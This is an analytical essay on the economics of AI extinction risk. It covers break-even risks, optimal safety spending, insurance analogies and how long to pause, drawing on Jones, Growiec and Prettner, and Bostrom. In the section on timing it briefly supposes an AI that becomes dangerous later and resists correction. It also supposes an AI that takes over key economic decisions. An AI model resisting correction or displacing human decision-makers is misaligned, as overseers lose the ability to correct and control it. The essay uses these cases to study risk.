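With gamma at 2, halving mortality raises welfare under AI from 341.7 units to 458, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29.0 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the break-even risk would still be about 26 percent. Extra money can add at most 1 unit of utility to a year that already provides 6, but an extra year of life adds all 6. In its summary of a 2023 lecture by Jones, Markus' Academy (2023) describes the planner as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

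These figures would put most risk estimates from AI researchers within the acceptable range. The median of 5 percent in the large survey is about equal to the break-even risk for growth alone when gamma is 2. The mean of 16 percent is more than three times that break-even risk, but it is acceptable if AI also halves mortality. Kokotajlo's estimate of 70 percent is too high in either case.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the break-even risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. Jones lowers the planner's overall discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. Without longer lives, the break-even risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a gamma of 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at a gamma of 3. It approaches zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy a much more valuable future, and most of the people in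 that future would have been rich even without AI.

If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises to about 91 percent at both values of gamma. Fewer deaths lower the overall discount rate from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent, so each unit of yearly utility is worth eleven times as much in total. But this result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant. When fewer people die, the population then grows faster forever, and the planner counts the welfare of everyone added. He argues that this assumption isn't essential, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population once, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still enormous, but the difference between 50 and 91 percent comes from endless population growth, which longer lives don't necessarily cause.

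Harsimony thinks it odd to let AI change the death rate but not the birth rate, and replaces both with a single rate of population growth. If AI raises that rate from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction, compared with 30 percent in Jones's version. Faster population growth would justify still larger risks, up to near-certain extinction, so harsimony makes each addition to the population count for less than the one before. Using the logarithm of population lowers the acceptable risk to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved function lowers it to 8 percent. Market prices and surveys of safety spending can't settle which function is right, because the choice depends on how much it matters that additional people exist.

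Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all of these break-even risks.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that a planner should accept almost no risk. They consider an AI that takes over the most important economic decisions, because they think growth can explode only once slow human decisions no longer hold it back. In their main case, growth reaches 30 percent a year, gamma is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent, and the planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance that the AI kills everyone at once. The limit rises to 45 percent with log utility and falls to about 1 in 87,000 with gamma at 2.

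The difference from Jones comes mainly from how the models value life. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner don't fit theirs to any such figure. They set utility to zero at subsistence consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With gamma at 1.5, people today would then already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so even explosive growth could add almost nothing. In Jones's model, they would have 75 percent.

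Put another way, their main case values a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an American who consumes $40,000 a year. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption and nothing else changes, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. A gamma of 1.5 doesn't justify valuing humanity's survival far more than people's spending on their own safety suggests, so that would need a separate argument.

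Their treatment of timing is more useful. An AI might be safe at first and become deadly later, for example because its goals no longer suit changed circumstances and it resists correction. In their main case, the planner accepts up to a 1.2 percent chance of extinction after fifty years, about four times the limit for immediate extinction. The limit is higher because, at a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss fifty years away counts for 22 percent as much as an immediate one. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner builds the AI only if it is at least 196 years away.

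A permanent danger is much harder to justify than a one-time risk. Growiec and Prettner also let the hazard rise as consumption grows. When it rises without limit, their planner essentially never builds the AI if gamma is 1.5 or more. In Jones's adoption model, a permanent hazard is hard to justify even if it stays constant. With gamma at 2, growth of 10 percent justifies a one-time risk of 4.9 percent but a permanent hazard of only about 0.1 percent a year. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable hazard rises by exactly half a percentage point, to 0.6 percent, because the model counts deaths from catastrophe and disease equally.

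### If waiting makes AI safer

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk is a fixed property of the technology. Jones notes that safety work might lower it, in which case the planner should perhaps delay AI until further delay no longer helps, and only then apply Jones's break-even risks.

Houlden tested this with an AI that brings 30 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual hazard. He assumed that a six-month pause would lower the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause reduced welfare, by up to about 0.4 percent, because it postponed the fast growth. In the best case, which required a low gamma, it raised welfare by 3.27 percent, considerably more than the largest loss.

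Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At 10 percent, a five-year pause lowers the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on the best of the nearby options and missed better ones farther away. With the corrected code, some pause is best at higher values of gamma too. A rough calculation supports the correction. With gamma at 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, a pause of ten to twenty years raises expected welfare by about 1 percent compared with no pause.

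Readers could naturally take the original post to mean that people with a realistic gamma should either use AI immediately or never use it. The correction reverses that conclusion, but it doesn't show that a pause would work, because Houlden assumed that the hazard would fall. He says that pausing is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research.

Even a small reduction in risk can justify waiting. Suppose that in the adoption model, with gamma at 2, an AI offers 10 percent growth and halves mortality but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If the choice is now or never, the planner should adopt it, since the risk is far below the break-even level of 29 percent. But if waiting a year would lower the risk to 9.5 percent, the planner should wait. If the AI offers only growth and has a 4 percent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.12 percentage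 points. The break-even risk is therefore little help in deciding whether to slow down, because hardly anyone who wants to slow down proposes to give up AI's benefits forever.

### If there is a safer kind of AI

The planner might also have a third option. Growiec and Prettner describe a future in which humans have powerful AI but keep making the important decisions. They expect growth to be faster than today, though not explosive, and assume that this kind of AI poses no existential risk. That assumption is optimistic, since people could still misuse such systems to kill on a huge scale.

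If the safer AI brought 4.5 percent growth, switching to a riskier AI with 10 percent growth would justify a risk of only 2.1 percent at a gamma of 2, down from 4.9 percent. Medical advances from the safer AI would make a bigger difference. If an AI under human control could halve mortality by itself, the break-even risk for the dangerous AI would drop from 29.0 to 4.3 percent, even if the safer AI added nothing to growth. The case for taking large risks therefore depends on whether such medical advances require the dangerous AI.

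Another problem is that risk accumulates over repeated decisions. AI companies release one model after another, and each release might carry its own risk. Harsimony points out that a society that keeps accepting large one-time risks will eventually be ruined. Accepting a 29 percent risk four times leaves a 25 percent chance of survival. The total risk stays limited only if the risk accepted each time keeps shrinking.

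### Who takes the gamble

Jones's planner acts for everyone, but people have good reasons to disagree about the gamble. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for growth of 10 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and would accept less than 0.8 percent. For anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year, which includes most of humanity, the formula implies that a year of life is worth less than a year's consumption. That can't be right, because people need to be alive to consume anything. Jones's numbers describe Americans, so a planner for the whole world would need different ones.

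The formula also implies that the richest people should be the most cautious. But Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, and that these people seem unusually willing to risk a catastrophe and may feel forced to by their competitors. In the adoption model, a decision-maker with a gamma near 1 would accept a 35 percent chance of extinction in return for growth alone, about seven times the risk that people with a gamma of 2 would want anyone to take for them.

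## How much to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe

Giving up growth to make AI safer is like buying insurance in that people accept a sure loss to protect themselves against a disaster that may never happen. Unlike most insurance, it cannot compensate anyone after extinction, so its value depends on how much it lowers the chance of extinction.

### What kind of insurance this is

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to deal with a possible loss. Market insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one. For example, a homeowner pays a premium every year and gets a new house if the old one burns down. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as sprinklers do, and self-protection makes it less likely, as safe wiring does.

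*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these distinctions to whole countries. A government can buy self-insurance against AI catastrophes that leave survivors. Food stocks and backup power, for example, would reduce deaths from an attack on the electricity grid, though they wouldn't prevent the attack. The loss from extinction can't be reduced, so only self-protection is possible. Safety research, monitoring and slowdowns are all forms of self-protection, if they work.

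One of the main attractions of insurance is that it makes the worst outcome better, which self-protection doesn't do. If a family pays for safer wiring and the house burns down anyway, they have lost both the house and the money they paid the electrician. For this reason, more risk-averse people don't necessarily buy more self-protection, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984, published 1985) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*.

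Suppose someone has $100,000, might lose $60,000 of it, and can pay $3,000 to make the loss 5 percentage points less likely. On average the payment breaks even, because 5 percent of $60,000 is $3,000. A moderately risk-averse person (one with log utility) should pay if it cuts the probability of the loss from 10 percent to 5, but not if it cuts it from 60 percent to 55. In the second case the loss will probably happen anyway, and the $3,000 will then come out of the remaining $40,000. Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* similarly finds that, among people who can also save, the more risk-averse spend more to reduce the probability of a loss only if the loss is unlikely enough.

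This reason for refusing doesn't apply to extinction, since money is worth nothing to people who are dead. But risk aversion isn't an extra reason to pay. Homeowners pay premiums that exceed their expected claims because they prefer a small certain loss to a large uncertain one. But the value of a statistical life already includes what people will pay to avoid a small chance of death, so adding a markup for caution would count their caution twice.

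Market insurance might still change how AI companies behave. A company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, unless the insurer can see its precautions and charge less for them, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains in a summary of Ehrlich and Becker. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance for frontier AI would reduce harm overall. One problem Trout considers is that companies may be "judgment-proof," or unable to pay for all the damage they might do. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, but the lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion.

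Some people would therefore make AI companies pay for the risk in advance. One calculation in the LessWrong discussion of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* puts the premium at about $100 billion a year. It multiplies forecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 by the value of the world, taken as twenty years of its output, and spreads the cost over 77 years. No insurer could pay such a claim, so the premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous activity. It would protect people only if companies reduced the risk to avoid paying it, or if the government spent the money on safety.

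### What a payment has to achieve

The value of a statistical life can be used to judge whether a safety measure is worth paying for. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts US GDP at about $85,000 per person and uses the government's figure of $10 million per life. One percent of a year's GDP is then $850 per person, which is 0.0085% of $10 million. Spending that much once is therefore worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000.

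If the economy loses three points of growth once and never recovers them, output is 3 percent lower in every later year. That costs $2,550 per person each year, or $102,000 over the 40 years that a middle-aged American has left, ignoring discounting and further growth. The total is 40 times the cost of spending 3 percent of GDP on safety for a single year. To be worth that much, the lost growth has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

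| What people give up | Cost per person | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP, once | $850 | 0.0085 points |
| 1% of GDP every year for ten years | $8,500 | 0.085 points |
| Three points of growth, never recovered | $102,000 | 1.0 points |
| A one-year delay in a switch from 2% to 10% growth | $247,000 | 2.5 points |
| A two-year delay in the same switch | $477,000 | 4.8 points |

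If the risk is 5 percent, the median estimate in the large survey of AI researchers, giving up three percentage points of growth is worthwhile only if it removes at least a fifth of that risk. A two-year delay would have to remove nearly all of it, so Amodei's proposal would look like a bad trade under his own growth forecast.

But the last two rows greatly exaggerate the cost of delay, because they value every lost dollar as if people were no richer than today. In Jones's adoption model, which allows for rising incomes, a year's delay of the growth-only AI with a 4 percent risk is worthwhile at a gamma of 2 if it cuts that risk by just 0.12 percentage points.

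Like Jones's earlier models, the test treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. It also assumes that people would pay for a large cut in risk at the same rate as for a tiny one, which is doubtful.

### Jones's estimate

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it less dangerous, which is a different choice from the one in his earlier models. He also assumes that this spending doesn't slow AI down, so his results apply more directly to safety budgets than to pauses. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026 to work as a paid employee of Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article on weak links. He wrote the 2025 paper more than a year before his leave began.

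In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. A single moment of danger comes at the end of a period of about ten years, and everyone who survives it lives out the rest of their life. The person should keep adding to the safety budget until the last dollar would do as much good as consumption. Jones turns this condition into a rule:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*

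Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *L* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

Jones first puts cautious guesses into the rule. Dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person gives an *L* of about 180. He sets the risk at 1 percent over the next two decades and *η* at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Multiplying *η*, the risk and *L* (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP. This is only a rough guide, because *η* depends on how much society already spends. When a budget is close to zero, raising it by 1 percent hardly changes the risk.

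Jones therefore builds a fuller version that specifies how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent without safety spending, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it. Jones also assumes that the danger comes after ten years and that the typical person cares only about their own life.

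With these inputs, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk were 0.5 percent, the best share would be 8.3 percent. It would be 5.9 percent if money could remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people also gave some weight to one future generation as large as the present one.

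Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and only 13 percent of the runs gave zero.

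### When the best amount is zero

Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar does less good than consumption would. Jones reduces this to a product of three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 in the baseline
- the number of years of spending, which is 10
- what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, which is about 0.6 of a year's GDP

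Spending is worthwhile whenever the product exceeds 1, and here it is 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

The 10 in this product is a mistake. Ten years of spending buy about ten times as much safety as one year, but they also cost ten times as much, and the March 2025 version of the paper counts only the extra safety. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs $134,000 per person and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. Without the 10, the product is 0.3, so with Jones's baseline inputs the best amount to spend is zero.

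When the full cost is counted, the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones calculates for a 0.5 percent risk is right for a 5 percent risk, and his 15.8 percent is right for a 10 percent risk. The rough figure of 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent a year if the spending lasts a decade. In the main simulations, the share of runs in which society should spend nothing rises from a third to more than four-fifths. With risks of up to 10 percent, that share is about half.

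Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 percent probability is enough to justify actions that are large in economic terms. With the corrected arithmetic, that holds only if safety spending is more effective than he assumed, which it may well be. He assumed that removing half of the removable risk would take a year's GDP, or $32 trillion. It is hard to believe that it would take that much, and he chose the figure to illustrate the model rather than estimating it from evidence.

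The table shows the best amount to spend each year for a decade if halving the removable risk costs 100%, 10% or 1% of a year's GDP. The other assumptions are Jones's, and the cost is counted for all ten years.

| Cost of removing half of the removable risk | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 trillion | 0 | 8.3% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |
| $3.2 trillion | 2.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
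| $320 billion | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

When safety is cheap, the size of the risk has little effect on the best budget. At $320 billion, making the risk ten times as high less than doubles the best budget, because most of the removable risk is gone before the whole budget is spent. When safety is expensive, the best choice can be to spend nothing or a sixth of all output, depending on the size of the risk. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent could still agree on a budget if they thought safety research worked well.

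Placing a higher value on survival also raises the best amount to spend on reducing the risk. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports that in Growiec and Prettner's model, society would give up over 90 percent of its consumption to prevent extinction by AI, even if people were much less worried about risk than research suggests. The model uses a very high value for a year of life, so this result is a poor guide to how much to spend.

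### Comparisons with Covid and airbags

Jones got the idea for his paper from the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed roughly 0.3 percent of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mainly by limiting their economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests a similar payment might be worthwhile.

Jones admits that the pandemic was short, and that few people believe 4 percent was the best amount to spend. The comparison has other weaknesses. Some of that output would have been lost even if nobody had tried to avoid infection, because sick people can't work. The 0.3 percent is also the death rate after people took precautions, and the value of those precautions depends on how many more would have died without them. At $3,400 per person, the lost output was worthwhile if it saved at least 0.034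 percent of the population, or about 115,000 Americans. That threshold should be somewhat higher because Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years left.

People could also lower their own risk from Covid by staying at home, which wouldn't protect them from an AI catastrophe. So although people gave up a lot to avoid Covid, they may not pay for AI safety unless a government organizes it.

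Airbags are a better-understood example. Justin Wolfers used them in his September 2026 essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which he summarizes in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026). Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $50 billion, and nobody sees airbags as opposition to driving. Drawing on Jones's paper, Wolfers argues that the US could reasonably spend 1 percent of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, on AI safety.

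In expected lives saved, the 5,000 lives a year in the airbag example are equivalent to lowering the chance that all 340 million Americans die by about 1.5 in 100,000. If $6 billion of AI safety work achieves that reduction each year, it is as good a purchase as airbags. Spending 1 percent of GDP, about $320 billion, has to save an expected 32,000 lives a year to break even, and more than 250,000 to match airbags.

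But safety engineers can count how many people die in cars with and without airbags. No such count exists for AI catastrophes, and a year without one is weak evidence that the spending helped. Airbags also don't make cars slower. Wolfers's producer asked him whether AI safety could likewise leave AI working just as well. Some measures could, such as guarding model weights, but delaying a model is more like lowering the speed limit.

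### What governments should count

These calculations mostly ignore future generations, which makes them easier for governments to use. Longtermism is the view that the huge number of people who might live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Taken strictly, it would justify cutting existential risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on longtermism. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

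For example, if the US government could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 340,000 American lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion, or more than a tenth of annual US GDP. This estimate leaves out everyone in other countries.

Even a little concern for future generations can change the answer, though. In the corrected version of Jones's baseline, with a 1 percent risk and very expensive safety, the best amount to spend on safety is zero for people who care only about themselves. It rises to about 2.6 percent of GDP a year if they give one future generation the weight that Jones suggests. When the risk is several percent or safety is fairly cheap, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending. Otherwise, the decision depends on what people owe to future generations.

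AI companies have much weaker reasons to spend on safety. A company pays for all of its own safety work, but most of the benefit goes to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Jones therefore thinks that companies left to themselves will almost certainly spend too little. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and use the revenue for safety research. The tax would also slow growth by making AI development slightly more expensive.

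### Current spending and what more could buy

According to Faster, Please!, Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety at $50 million in 2020. That was about 15 cents per American. Spending has surely grown a lot since then, though totals are hard to compare because companies don't always separate safety work from other research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell.

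Even if spending is now a hundred times as high, it is only $5 billion a year, less than Americans spend on airbags and about 0.016 percent of US GDP. Every nonzero amount in the table of best budgets is at least thirty times larger. In Jones's model, $5 billion a year would be about right only if a few billion dollars were enough to remove half of the removable risk, or if more money would hardly help at all.

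The case for moderately higher spending is stronger than the case for spending 1 percent of GDP. Another $5 billion has to save an expected 500 American lives to break even, which means lowering the risk by about 1.5 in a million. If the risk is anywhere near 5 percent, it is hard to be confident that research can't lower it by that much. Research and precautions also usually have diminishing returns, so the first few billion dollars probably do more good than the last few billion of a $320 billion budget.

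In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans mentions a figure between these two. He describes Jones's paper as showing that society should be willing to pay $100 billion to significantly reduce the existential risk from AI. That is about 0.3 percent of US GDP and 2,000 times the 2020 estimate.

The field probably could not use hundreds of billions of dollars soon. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including salary and computing power, a budget of $320 billion would pay for 320,000 of them, while the 2020 budget would have paid for 50. Learning to do this work takes years, so at first much of the extra money would raise the pay of people who already do it. Some of it would attract researchers from capability work. They would bring useful skills, and their departure would slow capability research a little, though that slowdown would be a further economic cost.

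Far more money could go to computing power. Spending on data centers is about $840 billion a year, and 1 percent of GDP is nearly two-fifths of that. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, so with more chips they might also do the work of some of the missing researchers. But more chips would help only if people had good experiments to run on them, and relying on AI systems to make AI safe is risky if those systems aren't trustworthy.

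Governments could also fund defenses that don't require a theory of how to align AI, such as fixing software vulnerabilities, guarding model weights, and making masks and vaccines quickly in a pandemic. These defenses would do more against human misuse and limited attacks than against a superintelligent system that can find ways around them, so even heavy spending might remove only part of the risk. Jones considers such a case, in which spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

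Increasing the budget in steps would avoid some of the waste, because funders could stop when extra money no longer produced useful work. But if spending is now $5 billion and doubles every year, it will take six years to reach 1 percent of GDP. If dangerous systems arrive before then, most of the money will come too late to help unless developers delay those systems.

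## The lives lost while waiting

Delaying dangerous AI systems also delays any cures they would bring. About 62 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a two-year delay might result in around 100 million more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this case in detail. His argument shocked many people who knew his earlier work, which put preventing human extinction ahead of almost everything else.

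### Surgery for a fatal condition

People who fear AI sometimes compare building it to playing Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares it to risky heart surgery instead. Anyone can stay safe from Russian roulette by not playing, but a patient with severe heart disease will probably die soon without an operation, so surgery may be worth having even if it often kills people.

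Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because we will all die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse aging. It might also help prevent wars and stop engineered pandemics, so people who refuse to build it would still face those dangers.

His analysis counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about 8 billion people, and the generations that would have followed don't count.

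The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that death rate forever would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

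(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. The result also depends on how many people get the treatment. If AI could add all 1,360 years but only one person in a hundred received them, the break-even risk would be about 25 percent.

### How long to wait

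Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks when to launch it. In his basic timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but some people die of ordinary causes before AI can save them. Another year of waiting is worthwhile, roughly, as long as

yearly fall in risk > yearly death rate × chance that the launch succeeds

The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives people 40 more years on average. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year and lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which is a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has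 fallen to 19 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Bostrom then discounts future years at 3 percent, which makes 1,400 more years worth about 33 years today and the 40 years people expect without AI worth 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97 to 44 percent. If life after AI is also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk rises to 72 percent.

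Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, which suggests that each extra year is worth less than the one before. To reflect this, the model uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, this makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times.

The table shows the best delay as each of these adjustments is added to the ones before it.

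| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | none | 4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
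| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the basic model in the last row, but a commenter in the paper's forum discussion found that this is a misprint for 31.4.

The longest delays occur when the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, further waiting soon adds little. If it hardly improves at all, waiting is usually pointless, although the best choice can be never to launch if the risk is high enough.

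The basic model also makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is, at least at first. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.76 percent of the world's population, while the death rate in the model is 2.5 percent. Today's population is fairly young, so most of its deaths are decades away. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the error is largest for delays of a few years, which are the ones Amodei and his critics are arguing about.

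If the risk is 5 percent, a two-year delay must lower it by 4.7 percentage points, nearly all of it, to be worthwhile under the model's death rate. With the actual death rate, 1.3 points is enough. At a steady death rate of 1 percent, the figure Jones uses, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is almost nine years instead of eight months. But if the risk starts at 5 percent and falls at the same rate, launching immediately is still best.

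The speed of safety progress matters much more than the launch date. In the basic model with a 20 percent risk, launching after the best delay of eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,121 years, only about a year more than launching immediately. If safety work removed half the risk each year instead of a tenth, life expectancy would be 1,271 years. This supports Amodei's objection to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so they should ask how to build it as well as whether to.

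### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a superintelligent system, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During the pause, safety researchers can test the system directly and use it to speed up their work, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which results will carry over. He expects safety research to progress rapidly at first, with diminishing returns later.

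In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, and then by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five. With all the adjustments in the table, the best pause is about four months for a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years for a 20 percent risk and 6.3 years for an 80 percent risk. If such a system would normally be five years away, a planner who faced a 20 percent risk would skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

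The advice to hurry depends on these rates, which are illustrative. It also assumes that developers who have raced to build the system can stop. Bostrom says that any lead a developer has is a few months, so a 1.3-year pause would require rivals to cooperate.

Amodei's proposal is closer to this advice than it may seem, because he thinks models have only recently become capable enough for a slowdown to be useful. If he is right, some of the rapid safety progress Bostrom expects may already be possible.

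A badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Poorly written rules could keep safety researchers busy with paperwork. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programs that the public can't monitor. Governments might build intrusive controls to enforce the pause and then keep them. People would also remain exposed to dangers from existing AI that better systems might have reduced. Computing power could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

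A pause might also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom compares the decision to launch to getting into cold water. A swimmer who plans to go in soon can put it off each time the moment comes, and leaders who are neither old nor sick might keep postponing a launch in the same way.

For these reasons he finds a pause by a leading developer alone relatively attractive, since it ends when a competitor catches up. Decker opposes this kind of pause.

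One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that many of these dangers come from failed pauses, and that a successful global pause would avoid them. That is partly true, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure it will succeed. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Young and old

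The best launch date for a person depends on their age and health. In the basic model, AI is assumed to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People who already have that rate should want to wait as long as the risk keeps falling and they stay young. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with a 6 percent chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately at any risk below 36 percent. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

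Many philosophers think society should give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor gain most from an early launch. But if the launch fails, children arguably end up worst off, because they lose nearly their whole lives.

Some people would say that a life is full by 70 and later years add little. That would favor a much longer delay, since a failed launch could stop young people from reaching 70. Bostrom thinks old age seems less valuable mainly because people spend it in poor health, which AI might fix. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people want to stay alive, but not whether a person's thousandth year would be worth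 as much as their fiftieth.

### What changes if future people count

Bostrom's earlier conclusion was almost the opposite. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second humanity delayed settling them.

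The paper argues for safety, even though this seems like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. In the basic 2026 model, with a 5 percent risk, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is about 23 million times as much.

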